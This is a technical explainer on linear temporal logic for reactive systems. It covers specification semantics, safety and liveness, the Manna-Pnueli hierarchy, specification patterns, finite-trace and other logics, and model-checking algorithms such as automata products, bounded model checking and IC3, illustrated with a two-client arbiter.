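# Temporal-logic specifications for reactive systems: verification, controller synthesis, monitors and shields

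## What does a temporal-logic specification say about a reactive system?

A reactive system is a computer system that runs indefinitely and keeps responding to inputs from an environment it does not control. Examples include operating systems, traffic controllers, factory robots and the circuits that control access to a chip's shared communication bus. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what such a system must never do and must eventually do. An LTL formula is true or false of one complete run, and a system satisfies the formula if it is true of every run the system can produce.

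The logic entered computer science in 1977 as an aid to proving programs correct by hand. Automatic tools and industrial languages came later. Vardi's *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* traces the development from LTL to PSL, a standard language for specifying chip designs that combines LTL with regular expressions, clocks and resets.

### Programs that halt and systems that do not

A sorting program takes a list, sorts it and stops, so its specification relates the state before the run to the state after it. The classical notation is the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before program C runs, then Q holds when C ends. A reactive system, such as an operating system, has no final state in which to test Q. Its specification has to separate good sequences of states from bad ones (Piterman, 2022, *Reactive Synthesis*).

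In *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, Harel and Pnueli (1985) singled out reactive systems as a class whose behaviour was particularly hard to describe satisfactorily. According to Harel, Lachover and colleagues (1990) in *STATEMATE*, a specification must describe how inputs and outputs relate over time; a table of which output results from which input is not enough. Tabajara and Vardi (2021) write in *Linear Temporal Logic* that these systems are hard to design correctly because they can run indefinitely and their state at any moment depends on the entire history of their inputs.

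Harel (2009), in *Statecharts in the Making*, recalls consulting on the avionics of the Lavi fighter aircraft in the early 1980s. He would ask the engineers what happened when someone pressed a certain button, and they would find an answer in one volume of the specification, then an exception in the other. By the eighth or ninth follow-up question, even the customer, the air force, did not know the answer. Yet the same engineers could give the exact algorithm for measuring the distance to a target.

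Amir Pnueli had already proposed a language for statements about ongoing behaviour. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), he observed that the classical approach to correctness covered only programs with a beginning and an end. It left out operating systems and real-time programs, for which halting is abnormal. For these "cyclic" programs he concentrated on two notions, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the run. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later, as when an operating system grants every request.

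One can write an eventuality with explicit time variables: for every time t1 at which a request arrives, there is a time t2 ≥ t1 at which the system grants it. Pnueli thought a logic with its own clock variable might be too powerful, because it obscures which properties of time a proof needs. He turned to tense logic, the branch of philosophical logic that studies phrases such as "it will be the case that", and took from it two operators that leave time implicit: G for "henceforth always" and F for "at some time from now on". If p means that a request arrives and q means that the system grants it, the eventuality becomes G(p → F q). F includes the present, so a grant at the same moment as the request satisfies the formula, and LTL has kept that convention. The operators "next" and "until" came later.

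### Traces and Mealy machines

The smallest parts of an LTL formula are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, such as "client 1 requests". For a reactive system, they are divided into two disjoint sets, the inputs I, which the environment controls, and the outputs O, which the system controls. The modeller chooses how long a step lasts, for example one clock cycle for a circuit or perhaps one action for a software agent. Within a step, the environment usually moves first and the system responds. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) describe this order in *SemML 2.0* for their tool, which builds controllers from formulas.

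A trace t = t[0] t[1] t[2] … is an infinite sequence of subsets of I ∪ O, where t[k] is the set of propositions that are true at step k. Real systems eventually stop, so *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) extends a finite run by repeating its last state forever. Tasks with a natural end, which are common in robotics and planning, can also be specified in LTLf, which is LTL interpreted over finite traces.

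A Mealy machine is a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and its current input. Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, write it as M = (S, s0, δ, γ), where

- S is a finite set of states and s0 is the initial one;
- δ maps a state and a set of true inputs to the next state;
- γ maps a state and a set of true inputs to a set of true outputs.

When the machine reads input set x in state s, it emits γ(s, x) and moves to δ(s, x), adding the element x ∪ γ(s, x) to the trace. Each infinite sequence of inputs thus yields exactly one trace. The machine satisfies a formula φ, written M ⊨ φ, if every such trace satisfies φ, however unlikely its inputs.

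A reactive system's output at each step can depend only on the inputs so far. Piterman illustrates this with a specification under which the output at step 0 is on if and only if the input is on at some time. Every input sequence has a correct output, but no machine produces a correct output for all of them, because it must set the output at step 0 before the later inputs arrive.

### Grammar and semantics

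The core grammar has five cases, where p stands for any atomic proposition:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

X is "next" and U is "until". Conjunction (∧) and implication (→) abbreviate combinations of ¬ and ∨ in the usual way, and → binds more weakly than either ∧ or ∨. Write t, i ⊨ φ for "φ holds on trace t at step i". The definition goes case by case:

```
t, i ⊨ p        iff   p ∈ t[i]
t, i ⊨ ¬φ       iff   t, i ⊨ φ does not hold
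t, i ⊨ φ ∨ ψ    iff   t, i ⊨ φ  or  t, i ⊨ ψ
t, i ⊨ X φ      iff   t, i+1 ⊨ φ
t, i ⊨ φ U ψ    iff   for some k ≥ i:  t, k ⊨ ψ,
                      and t, j ⊨ φ for every j with i ≤ j < k
```

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Three more operators follow from these:

- F φ ("eventually") is true U φ, so φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") is ¬F ¬φ, so φ holds now and at every later step.
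- φ W ψ ("weak until") is (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

φ U ψ is false on any trace where ψ never holds, but φ W ψ is true on such a trace if φ holds forever.

### The arbiter

An arbiter is a circuit that shares one resource, such as a bus, between several clients. With two clients, its inputs are the requests r1 and r2 and its outputs are the grants g1 and g2. The specification has a mutual exclusion formula and, for each client i, a response formula:

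- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2): the arbiter never issues both grants in the same step.
- G(r_i → g_i ∨ X g_i): the arbiter grants every request of client i at once or at the next step.

Textbook versions of the example, including the one in Finkbeiner and Klein, usually use a weaker response formula, G(r_i → F g_i), which allows the grant to come at any later step. For client 1, the trace below satisfies this weaker formula but violates the stronger one. Nothing happens from step 5 on.

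| Step | Inputs | Outputs | g1 ∨ X g1 | r1 → g1 ∨ X g1 | r1 → F g1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r1, r2 | g1 | true | true | true |
| 1 | none | g2 | false | true | true |
| 2 | r1 | none | false | **false** | true |
| 3 | none | none | true | true | true |
| 4 | none | g1 | true | true | true |
| 5 onward | none | none | false | true | true |

The formula G(r1 → g1 ∨ X g1) holds if the implication in brackets is true at every step. At step 0, client 1 requests and g1 is in the same set, so the implication is true. At step 1 there is no r1, so the left side is false, which makes the implication true. Step 2 has r1 but not g1, so the implication is true there only if t[3] contains g1. It doesn't, so the trace violates the formula. The grant at step 4 is too late for this formula, but it is early enough for G(r1 → F g1), which requires only some g1 at step 2 or later for the request at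 step 2.

The other formulas hold on this trace, because the two grants never coincide and client 2, whose only request comes at step 0, gets its grant at step 1. The "until" formula r1 U g1 holds at step 0 because g1 is already true there, so r1 need not hold at all. It fails at step 2 because the next g1 comes at step 4 and r1 is false at step 3.

The unbounded formula requires that every request eventually be answered but sets no deadline, so an arbiter that keeps a client waiting for a million steps can still satisfy it. The bounded formula sets a deadline of one step. An observer can detect a violation of the bounded formula, a safety property, as soon as the deadline passes, but no finite wait proves a violation of the unbounded formula, a liveness property. Neither formula requires a separate grant for each request. If client 1 requests at steps 0 and 1, a single g1 at step 1 answers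 both.

Pnueli deliberately set aside the question of whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds, and his F and G could not have expressed the one-step deadline. Repeating a step of a trace never changes the truth of a formula whose only temporal operators are F and G, but an extra step between request and grant can break the deadline. Counting steps requires X. If three clients all request in the same step, the deadline would require three grants within two steps, but the arbiter may issue only one per step, so no arbiter could meet the bounded specification. The unbounded specification can still be met for any number of clients.

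Two states are enough for a machine that serves two clients. Finkbeiner and Klein describe one that keeps granting to the same client until the other requests. It can be written with states a and b. In state a, the machine outputs g1 and moves to b if r2 is present; otherwise it stays in a. In state b, it outputs g2 and moves to a if r1 is present; otherwise it stays in b. A request from the client whose turn it is gets a grant at once, and a request from the other client gets one a step later, so the machine also satisfies the bounded specification.

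It also issues grants that nobody requested, and the formulas do not forbid this. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives a more extreme example, a machine that alternates g1 and g2 forever regardless of the requests and also meets even the one-step deadline. An LTL specification determines only which traces are acceptable, so if it has too few formulas, some odd systems will satisfy it. Manna and Pnueli illustrate the danger with an arbiter that never grants anything, which would satisfy a specification that requires only mutual exclusion.

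The remedy is to add formulas. A specification is a conjunction of separate properties, so one can add or change a property without rewriting the rest, but it must be compatible with the others. For a single client, Křetínský and colleagues use G(r ↔ X g), which requires a grant one step after each request and forbids every other grant after step 0. If this formula applied to both clients and they made requests at the same step, both would have to receive grants at the next step, which would violate mutual exclusion.

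### Four uses of one formula

If an engineer already has a design for the arbiter, a model checker can check a model of that design against the formula. It examines every trace of the model, whereas a simulation would cover only some. If a trace violates the formula, the tool returns it as a counterexample. Pnueli's 1977 paper contains such a procedure for finite-state systems. To decide whether every p leads to a q, the procedure deletes all the states where q holds and searches the rest for an infinite run, under fair scheduling, that starts from a state where p holds.

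Synthesis constructs a machine from the formula and the split of its propositions into inputs and outputs, without needing an existing design. The machine must satisfy the formula whatever the inputs are, and if no such machine exists, synthesis reports that. The problem goes back to the logician Alonzo Church. For the two-client arbiter, the machine with states a and b would be a correct answer, even though it issues grants that no client requested.

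Some systems have no usable model, or have one too large to examine exhaustively, but a monitor can still read the trace while the system runs. On the trace in the table, a monitor for client 1's bounded formula reports a violation at step 3, when the deadline for the request at step 2 has passed. A monitor for G(r1 → F g1) would never reach a verdict on this or any other trace, because at each step the rest of the run could still satisfy or violate the formula.

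A shield changes the system's output before it takes effect. If the arbiter is about to issue both grants at once, the shield lets only one through. The choice may matter, because a client that requested at the previous step and got no grant must get one now. Sometimes the shield has to act even though the proposed output violates none of the formulas yet. For example, if both clients request at step 2 and the arbiter proposes no grant, both grants would be due at step 3, when mutual exclusion would permit only one. The shield must therefore issue a grant at step 2.

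## Which safety requirements can linear temporal logic express?

In everyday engineering, a safety requirement is one whose violation could hurt somebody, but in temporal logic a safety property is any property whose violations show up after finitely many steps. In 1977, Leslie Lamport informally distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happen, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happen. LTL can express properties of both kinds and many mixtures of them. It cannot express a limit on the probability of an accident, a distance in metres or the absence of an information leak, but other logics exist for those.

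### Bad prefixes

A property is a set of infinite traces, and an LTL formula expresses the set of traces that satisfy it. A bad prefix of a property P is a finite trace with no continuation in P.

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P begins with a bad prefix.
- P is a liveness property if it has no bad prefix, so every finite trace has at least one continuation in P.

Lamport notes in *Liveness* that an observer can recognise the violation of a safety property from a finite portion of a run, even if the run is infinite. He had formalised safety in 1984. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, added the definition of liveness and argued that no looser definition would work. A looser one would count some property with a bad prefix as liveness, but that prefix would be a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property would be partly a safety property. They admitted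 that they could not prove their definition correct, since "good thing" has no precise meaning to check it against. They also pointed out that a bad thing has to happen at some identifiable step, whereas a good thing may be spread over the whole run, as when a process makes progress infinitely often.

The arbiter with the one-step deadline has a safety specification, because a missed deadline completes a bad prefix. A conjunction can have shorter bad prefixes than any of its members. For example, if both clients request in the same step and neither gets a grant, the trace so far is already a bad prefix of the whole specification, though not of any single formula in it. This is the case in which a shield has to act early.

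Without the deadline, each response formula G(r_i → F g_i) is a liveness property, because any finite trace can continue with a grant to client i and no further requests. Adding mutual exclusion produces a specification that is neither a liveness property nor a safety property. It is not a liveness property because any finite trace in which both clients receive grants at the same time is a bad prefix. It is not a safety property because a trace on which client 1 waits forever and nothing else goes wrong violates it without having a bad prefix.

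### Splitting a property in two

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses a topology in which two traces are close when they share a long prefix. In this topology, the safety properties are the closed sets and the liveness properties are the dense sets. Manna and Pnueli give a version that uses only prefixes.

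Given a property P, let S be the set of traces that have no bad prefix of P, and let L be the set of traces that are in P or have a bad prefix of P. S is a safety property because any trace outside S begins with a bad prefix of P, and no continuation of that prefix is in S. L is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in L. If a finite trace has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. Otherwise, the finite trace is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are in L. A trace that is in L but not in P has a bad prefix, so it is not in S. The intersection of S and L is therefore P.

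For the arbiter without a deadline, S is mutual exclusion, and the two response formulas can be the liveness part. The formula r1 U g1 splits into r1 W g1, which forbids the request from lapsing before the grant, and F g1, which requires the grant to come.

The split tells an engineer which proof method to use. To prove a safety property, the engineer finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. To prove a liveness property, the engineer finds a quantity that measures the distance to the good thing and shows that it cannot go down forever without the good thing happening. The theorem shows less than it may seem to, because Alpern and Schneider also showed that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided that the system has at least two possible states. For the arbiter, adding to P every trace that ends in endless silence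 gives one liveness property, and adding to P every trace that ends in an endless grant to client 1 gives another. The intersection of these two properties is P.

### The hierarchy of Manna and Pnueli

Liveness covers demands as different as "at least once" and "again and again, forever". Manna and Pnueli sorted properties more finely, into six classes, each with a canonical form. In these forms, p and q stand for past formulas, which depend only on the current step and earlier ones. The last five rows of the table adapt their list of kinds of response, using a smoke alarm as the example, where s means there is smoke and a means the alarm sounds.

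| Class | Canonical form | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | G(s → a ∨ X a) | The alarm sounds within one step of any smoke |
| Guarantee | F p | s → F a | If there is smoke at step 0, the alarm sounds at some time |
| Obligation | conjunctions of G p ∨ F q | F s → F(s ∧ F a) | If there is ever smoke, the alarm sounds at least once, then or later |
| Recurrence | G F p | G(s → F a) | Whenever there is smoke, the alarm sounds, then or later |
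| Persistence | F G p | G(s → F G a) | After any smoke, the alarm eventually sounds without stopping |
| Reactivity | conjunctions of G F p ∨ F G q | G F s → G F a | If smoke keeps coming back forever, so does the alarm |

Some examples need rewriting to match the canonical form. For instance, G(s → F a) is a recurrence property because it holds exactly when there are infinitely many steps by which every occurrence of smoke so far has had an alarm at the same step or a later one, and a past formula can express this condition.

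The obligation class includes safety and guarantee, recurrence and persistence each include obligation, and reactivity includes everything that LTL can express. A conjunction of recurrence properties is also a recurrence property, so the arbiter specification without a deadline is in that class even with mutual exclusion included. The specification with the deadline is still a safety property. The hierarchy does not follow the distinction between safety and liveness. For example, F g1 and r1 U g1 are both guarantee properties, but only F g1 is a liveness property.

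The reactivity formula in the table allows an alarm to fail to respond to any finite number of fires. Manna and Pnueli warn against using such a formula as a design, because no implementation can determine by waiting whether requests will continue forever. A reasonable implementation has to try to respond to every request.

The class of a formula determines how simple a machine can recognise its traces. According to *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, in the documentation of the temporal-logic software library Spot, the recurrence properties are those that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise. Such an automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace, with one possible move per step, and accepts if it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

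### Alarms and deadlines

A fire inspector would call "if there is smoke, the alarm must eventually sound" a safety requirement, but a logician would call it a liveness property. Technical writing sometimes uses "safety" in the everyday sense too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for software agents built on language models, defines a safety property as any temporal-logic formula over the agent's actions and states. Its example, that authentication must precede data access, is also a safety property in the logician's narrower sense. "The agent eventually revokes its temporary credentials" would fit only the survey's definition.

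Like the arbiter's unbounded response formula, G(s → F a) sets no time limit, so an alarm that sounds a year after the fire satisfies it. An engineer can turn the requirement into a safety property by replacing F a with a deadline of k steps, written a ∨ X a ∨ X X a and so on up to k nested X operators. An alarm that never reacts then produces a bad prefix k steps after the first fire. So a safety property can require a system to act, although many familiar ones, such as mutual exclusion, only forbid behavior.

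Someone has to choose the deadline k, and may have to revise it if the hardware gets faster or a step changes meaning. If k is too small, the specification may be impossible to meet, as it was with three clients and a one-step deadline. The unbounded formula avoids these problems, so it is a useful abstraction early in a design, before anyone knows the timing.

### Patterns in real specifications

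Few specifications use more than a small part of LTL. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) set out to collect the recurring forms because they thought unfamiliar notation was keeping practitioners away from verification tools. One of their examples requires that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between the call and the opening of its doors there. Expressing this in LTL takes five nested "until" operators.

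Each of their patterns comes with ready-made formulas. Three of the commonest, as given in Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a page from the same project, are:

- Absence, G ¬P: P never happens. Mutual exclusion is the case where P is g1 ∧ g2.
- Precedence, ¬P W S: P does not happen before S has. With P as data access and S as authentication, this is the agent requirement above.
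- Response, G(P → F S): whenever P happens, S happens then or later.

After one authentication, the precedence formula allows every later access in the run, even after the user has logged out. Adding G(logout → (¬access W auth)) requires a new authentication after each logout before any further access.

A pattern also has a scope, the part of the run in which it applies. The scope can be the whole run, the part before some event R, the part after some event Q, or the stretch between Q and R. A variant of the last scope also applies if R never comes. For example, G(Q ∧ ¬R → (¬P W R)) forbids P from each Q until the next R, or forever if there is no R. If Q means that a machine's guard opens, R that it closes and P that the blade turns, this formula describes an ordinary interlock, which is a safety property in the formal sense and also protects people from injury.

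To test whether the patterns covered the specifications people write, Dwyer and colleagues gathered 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including hardware protocols, avionics, operating systems and user interfaces. They matched 511 of them, or 92 per cent, to a pattern. Response accounted for 245, universality (G P) for 119, absence for 85 and precedence for 26. Of the 511 matched specifications, 438 applied to the whole run.

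The sample was not random. The three researchers, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the specifications, including 139 written after the pattern system existed, all of which matched a pattern. But the same three patterns were also the most common in the 251 specifications from other people, so the researchers' own habits probably did not produce the ranking. About ten specifications contained clear errors, and the team counted these as matches where the intention was clear.

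Eventualities are common in practice. A typical entry in Specification Patterns' *Survey of Property Specifications* requires that pressing the button at a landing bring the lift to that landing with its doors open, and sets no time limit. Dwyer and colleagues found only eight specifications that demanded a response at the next step. So people often left the response time unbounded, at least in verification work of the 1990s. The templates, however, are mostly safety properties. Spot's documentation classifies 55 formulas from an earlier version of the pattern collection: 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties, and only six belong to the other four classes.

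### Counting steps

LTL cannot express "p holds at every even step" while leaving the odd steps unconstrained. *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) proves this and discusses a formula that seems to express the requirement, p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p). This formula also requires p to be false at every odd step, so it rejects the trace on which p is always true, even though that trace meets the requirement.

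His proof uses traces on which p holds for the first i steps, fails once and then holds forever. He showed by induction on the structure of the formula that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all such traces with i > n. Each X moves the evaluation one step along the trace and uses up one of the n occurrences, while "always" and "until" only combine truth values already covered by the induction. Steps count from 0, so p fails at step i, and the requirement is false on the trace if i is even and true if i is odd. Since the formula has the same value in both cases once i exceeds n, it cannot express the requirement.

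A regular expression can require p to hold at every other step, starting with the first, by repeating "p, then anything" forever. Linear temporal logic can express the same requirement with an auxiliary proposition q that alternates between true and false, using the formula q ∧ G(q ↔ X ¬q) ∧ G(q → p). In practice, this works if the designer can add q to the system's outputs. Wolper instead extended the logic with operators defined by grammars. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete for both the original and the extended logic, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input.

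### Traces that end

LTLf, the variant for tasks that end, keeps the grammar of LTL but reads formulas over a finite trace, with steps 0 to n − 1. Only the clauses for X and U change, as Neider and Roy (2025) show in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*:

```
t, i ⊨ X φ      iff   i < n−1  and  t, i+1 ⊨ φ
t, i ⊨ φ U ψ    iff   for some k with i ≤ k ≤ n−1:  t, k ⊨ ψ,
                      and t, j ⊨ φ for every j with i ≤ j < k
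```

Some formulas have a different meaning over finite traces. Over infinite traces, G F p means that p holds infinitely often. Over a finite trace, it means that p holds at the last step, because F p can be true at the last step only if p is true there, and if p is true there, F p is also true at every earlier step. F G p also means that p holds at the last step, so recurrence and persistence become the same condition. The unbounded response formula requires every response to occur by the end of the trace.

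At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false for every φ. So if a client makes a request at the last step and gets no grant at once, the arbiter's formula G(r1 → g1 ∨ X g1) is false, although the deadline has not passed. If such a trace should count as acceptable, the formula can use ¬X ¬g1 instead of X g1. This "weak next" is true at the last step and agrees with X at every other step.

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) showed that LTLf is less expressive than it may appear. It proposed a richer logic, LDLf, which adds regular expressions, so it can express the condition on even steps. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both logics, as Smith and Vardi (2021) note in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. An ordinary finite automaton can recognise the traces that satisfy any given LTLf formula, and Tabajara and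 Vardi credit this for much of LTLf's appeal in synthesis.

### Probabilities, physical quantities, branching and leaks

A system satisfies an LTL formula only if every trace does, so a robot that collides once in a billion runs fails G ¬collision, as does a robot that always collides. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can set a threshold on the probability of a behavior, using a model that assigns probabilities to the system's steps. For example, P≥0.99[¬collision U goal] holds in a state if a robot starting there has at least a 0.99 probability of reaching its goal without colliding first.

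LTL also measures time in steps rather than seconds, and its propositions are only true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued signals in continuous time. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its temporal operators carry time intervals, so G[0,60](d > 2) requires the distance d to stay above two metres for the next 60 seconds. STL formulas also have a margin, called robustness. The margin of d > 2 at any moment is d − 2. Negation flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller margin and "or" the larger, while G takes the smallest margin in its interval and F the largest. If the smallest distance in that minute is 2.3 metres, G[0,60](d > 2) holds with a margin of 0.3. A formula is true if its margin is positive and false if its margin is negative, but it can be either if the margin is exactly zero.

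LTL cannot express some requirements about what must remain possible, such as "from every reachable state, an operator can still bring the system back to reset", which can hold even if the operator never does so. Computation tree logic (CTL) expresses this requirement as AG EF reset, where A means "on all paths" and E means "on some path". Suppose a system can idle forever or reset at any time, so that AG EF reset holds. If the option to reset is removed, AG EF reset fails. But every remaining trace was already a trace of the original system, so every LTL formula that held before still holds, and none can be equivalent to AG EF reset.

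Information leaks require a comparison between traces. Suppose that client 2 of the arbiter should learn nothing about client 1's requests. HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over traces to LTL, can state this:

```
∀π. ∀π′.  G(r2_π ↔ r2_π′)  →  G(g2_π ↔ g2_π′)
```

LTL cannot express the requirement that, for any two traces of the system, if client 2 makes the same requests in both, it gets the same grants in both. The arbiter that alternates g1 and g2 regardless of requests satisfies this requirement. The two-state arbiter, which keeps granting to one client until the other requests, violates it. If it starts in state a and client 2 requests only at step 0, client 2 gets its grant at step 1. At step 2 it gets another grant only if client 1 made no request at step 1, so client 2 learns whether client 1 made one. An LTL formula can rule out this leak only by rejecting one of the two traces,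 each of which is harmless by itself. For the same reason, a monitor that judges one trace at a time cannot detect the leak.

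## How is an existing system checked against a formula?

A model checker must cover every trace of a finite-state model, but even a two-state model can have infinitely many, so the checker cannot check them one by one. The standard method for LTL reduces the question to a search of a finite graph. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)*, presented it as much simpler and cleaner than existing algorithms.

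### Negate, translate, combine, search

The method looks for a trace that the model can produce and the formula φ rejects.

1. Negate the formula. The traces that satisfy ¬φ are exactly the violations of φ.
2. Translate ¬φ into a Büchi automaton. Unlike the deterministic kind described earlier, it may have several possible moves at a step, and it accepts a trace if some choice of moves visits an accepting state infinitely often.
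3. Form the product of the model and the automaton. Its states are pairs of a model state and an automaton state. The product can move from one pair to another if the model can make its half of the move and the automaton can read the trace element that results.
4. Search the product for an accepting cycle, which is a cycle that the initial pair can reach and that contains an accepting automaton state.

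If there is such a cycle, the path to it followed by endless repetition of the cycle is a counterexample. If there is none, the model satisfies φ, because the product has finitely many pairs and a run with infinitely many accepting visits would have to return to some accepting pair, forming a cycle. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* also explains why φ is negated before it is translated. Negation adds only one symbol to the formula, while complementing the Büchi automaton after translation can enlarge it exponentially, on top of the exponential growth in the translation.

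Some properties also require an automaton with a choice of moves. Suppose that a deterministic Büchi automaton D accepted exactly the traces on which some request by client 2 never gets a grant. On a request followed by silence, D must reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. If a grant then arrives, followed by another request and silence, the new trace also leaves a request unanswered, so D must reach an accepting state again. Repeating this forever produces a trace that D accepts although every request on it gets a grant, so D cannot exist. The argument adapts one of Vardi's. An automaton with a choice of moves can express the same property with two states, as the next example shows.

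### An arbiter that always favours client 1

For example, an arbiter might have two states, n and w, where w means that client 2 is waiting. When client 1 requests, the arbiter outputs g1, and its next state is w if client 2 is also requesting or already waiting, and n otherwise. When client 1 does not request, the next state is always n, and the arbiter outputs g2 if client 2 is requesting or waiting.

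Client 2's bounded formula is G(r2 → g2 ∨ X g2). Its negation is F(r2 ∧ ¬g2 ∧ X ¬g2), which this automaton recognises:

```
q0 (initial)      any step          →  q0
                  r2 without g2     →  q1
q1                no g2             →  q2
q2 (accepting)    any step          →  q2
```

The search starts at the pair (n, q0). If both clients request at step 0, the arbiter outputs g1 and moves to w, and the automaton can move to q1. If client 1 requests again at step 1, the arbiter outputs g1 again and the automaton moves to q2, where it stays whatever happens next. The counterexample is therefore a bad prefix of two steps, {r1, r2, g1} followed by {r1, g1}.

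The unbounded formula G(r2 → F g2) has the negation F(r2 ∧ G ¬g2), with this automaton:

```
p0 (initial)      any step          →  p0
                  r2 without g2     →  p1
p1 (accepting)    no g2             →  p1
```

In p1 the automaton has no move for a step with g2, so a grant to client 2 ends that run. From (n, p0), a request by both clients leads to (w, p1). If client 1 then requests at every step, the product stays at (w, p1) forever, which is an accepting cycle of length one. The counterexample is {r1, r2, g1} followed by {r1, g1} repeated forever. Its first two steps are the same as before, but here they don't show a violation without the loop, because client 1 could still stop requesting.

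The fairer arbiter described earlier, which keeps granting to one client until the other requests, passes this check. The automaton can enter p1 only when client 2 requests while the arbiter is in state a. The arbiter then moves to b and outputs g2 at the next step. Since p1 has no transition on g2, the run ends there. No cycle contains p1, so the formula holds on every trace.

Dimitrova (2025) points out in *Synthesis of Infinite-State Reactive Systems (Part 1)* that when a check fails, somebody still has to find and fix the fault. Some recent systems, however, give the counterexample to a reasoning model for repair.

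### What the search costs

Each state of the automaton records which subformulas the rest of the trace must satisfy. The number of such sets can be exponential in the formula's length, and some formulas need that many states. For example, G(p ↔ X…X p), with n copies of X, requires the value of p to repeat every n steps. Each of the 2^n patterns of length n satisfies it when repeated forever. If the automaton could be in the same state after reading two different patterns u and v, it would also accept u followed by endless repetitions of v, which violates the formula. The automaton therefore needs at least 2^n states, which is more than a million for n = 20. The response formulas above need two or three states.

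The number of pairs in the product is at most the number of model states times the number of automaton states, and a depth-first search finds an accepting cycle in time linear in the size of the product. The running time is O(|M| · 2^O(|φ|)), where |M| is the number of states and transitions in the model and |φ| is the length of the formula. For a fixed formula, a model twice as large takes about twice as long to check. Vardi calls this bound reasonable because specifications are usually short.

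A program can save memory by generating the automaton piece by piece. It follows one path through the product and stores only the current pair, the next pair and one accepting pair to which the path must return. Each pair takes memory roughly proportional to the length of the formula plus the logarithm of the model's size. This procedure has to guess the right path, but a general theorem shows that systematic search can replace guessing if the memory is squared. Model checking is therefore in PSPACE. Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that it is also PSPACE-hard, because a short formula can describe the computation of any machine whose memory is polynomial in the size of its input. A much more efficient general method would therefore also solve every other problem in PSPACE efficiently.

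A check that takes time linear in the number of states can still be impractical. A circuit with 100 one-bit registers has 2^100 states, about 10^30, so a model whose description fits on a page may be far too large to search one state at a time. Engineers call this the state explosion problem.

### Safety as reachability

Every violation of a safety property begins with a bad prefix, so an automaton on finite traces can recognise the violations, and the search does not need to look for cycles. The system violates the property exactly when the product can reach an accepting state. A breadth-first search checks this and finds a shortest counterexample if one exists.

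An engineer can add the automaton to the design as extra registers. Client 2's deadline needs only one bit, d, which records whether client 2 requested at the previous step without getting a grant. The formula holds if and only if no reachable step has d true and g2 false. Checking any safety formula thus means checking that some condition P holds in every reachable state, and the most successful tools for large designs take the problem in this form.

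### Very large state spaces

Symbolic model checkers work with whole sets of states. Early ones represented a set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph in which each node tests one bit, so a single test can represent half of all the states. The checker starts with the set of initial states, computes all their successors in one operation, adds them to the set and repeats until the set stops growing. According to *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), BDDs scale badly on complex arithmetic, which prompted a shift to SAT solvers, programs that find values that make a Boolean formula true or report that none exist.

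Bounded model checking gives a SAT solver a formula that describes all runs of length k at once. If I describes the initial states and T the possible steps, the formula is

I(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ T(s(k−1), sk) ∧ (¬P(s0) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sk)).

A solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, P holds for the first k steps but may fail at step k + 1. The method is good at finding faults, but it proves P only if k is large enough to cover every reachable state, and engineers seldom know how large k must be.

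Induction can prove that P always holds with two queries, which check that P holds at the start and that every step preserves it, as in the proofs by hand described earlier. A property that passes both checks is called inductive, but many true properties are not inductive. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds three inputs a, b and c in two different orders. Four registers first store r1 = a + b, r2 = c, r3 = a + c and r4 = b. One cycle later, d1 = r1 + r2 and d2 = r3 + r4. The property d1 = d2 always holds, but the induction check fails because it also considers states the circuit never reaches, in which d1 = d2 but r1 + r2 ≠ r3 + r4. Adding the helper property r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 rules these states out and completes the proof.

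IC3, an algorithm from 2011, finds helper properties automatically. It keeps a series of formulas F0, F1, …, Fk, called frames. Each Fi is true in every state that the model can reach within i steps, and perhaps in others. The algorithm alternates between two phases:

- Blocking. IC3 takes a state s in Fk that violates P or can lead to a violation, and uses a SAT solver to ask whether any other state in F(k−1) leads to s in one step. If none does, IC3 excludes s, along with as many similar states as the same argument allows. If some state t does, IC3 repeats the question for t one frame earlier. A chain that goes back to an initial state is a counterexample.
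- Propagation. IC3 copies each condition in Fi to the next frame if one more step cannot break it. When two neighbouring frames become equal, no step leads out of them, so they form an inductive property that implies P.

IC3 is the leading method for proving hardware safety properties, but its conditions are simple combinations of individual bits. For the adding circuit with W-bit registers, it needs on the order of 2^W conditions to express the one-line equation r1 + r2 = r3 + r4. Su and colleagues note that 46 problems in the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition were not solved by any participating tool.

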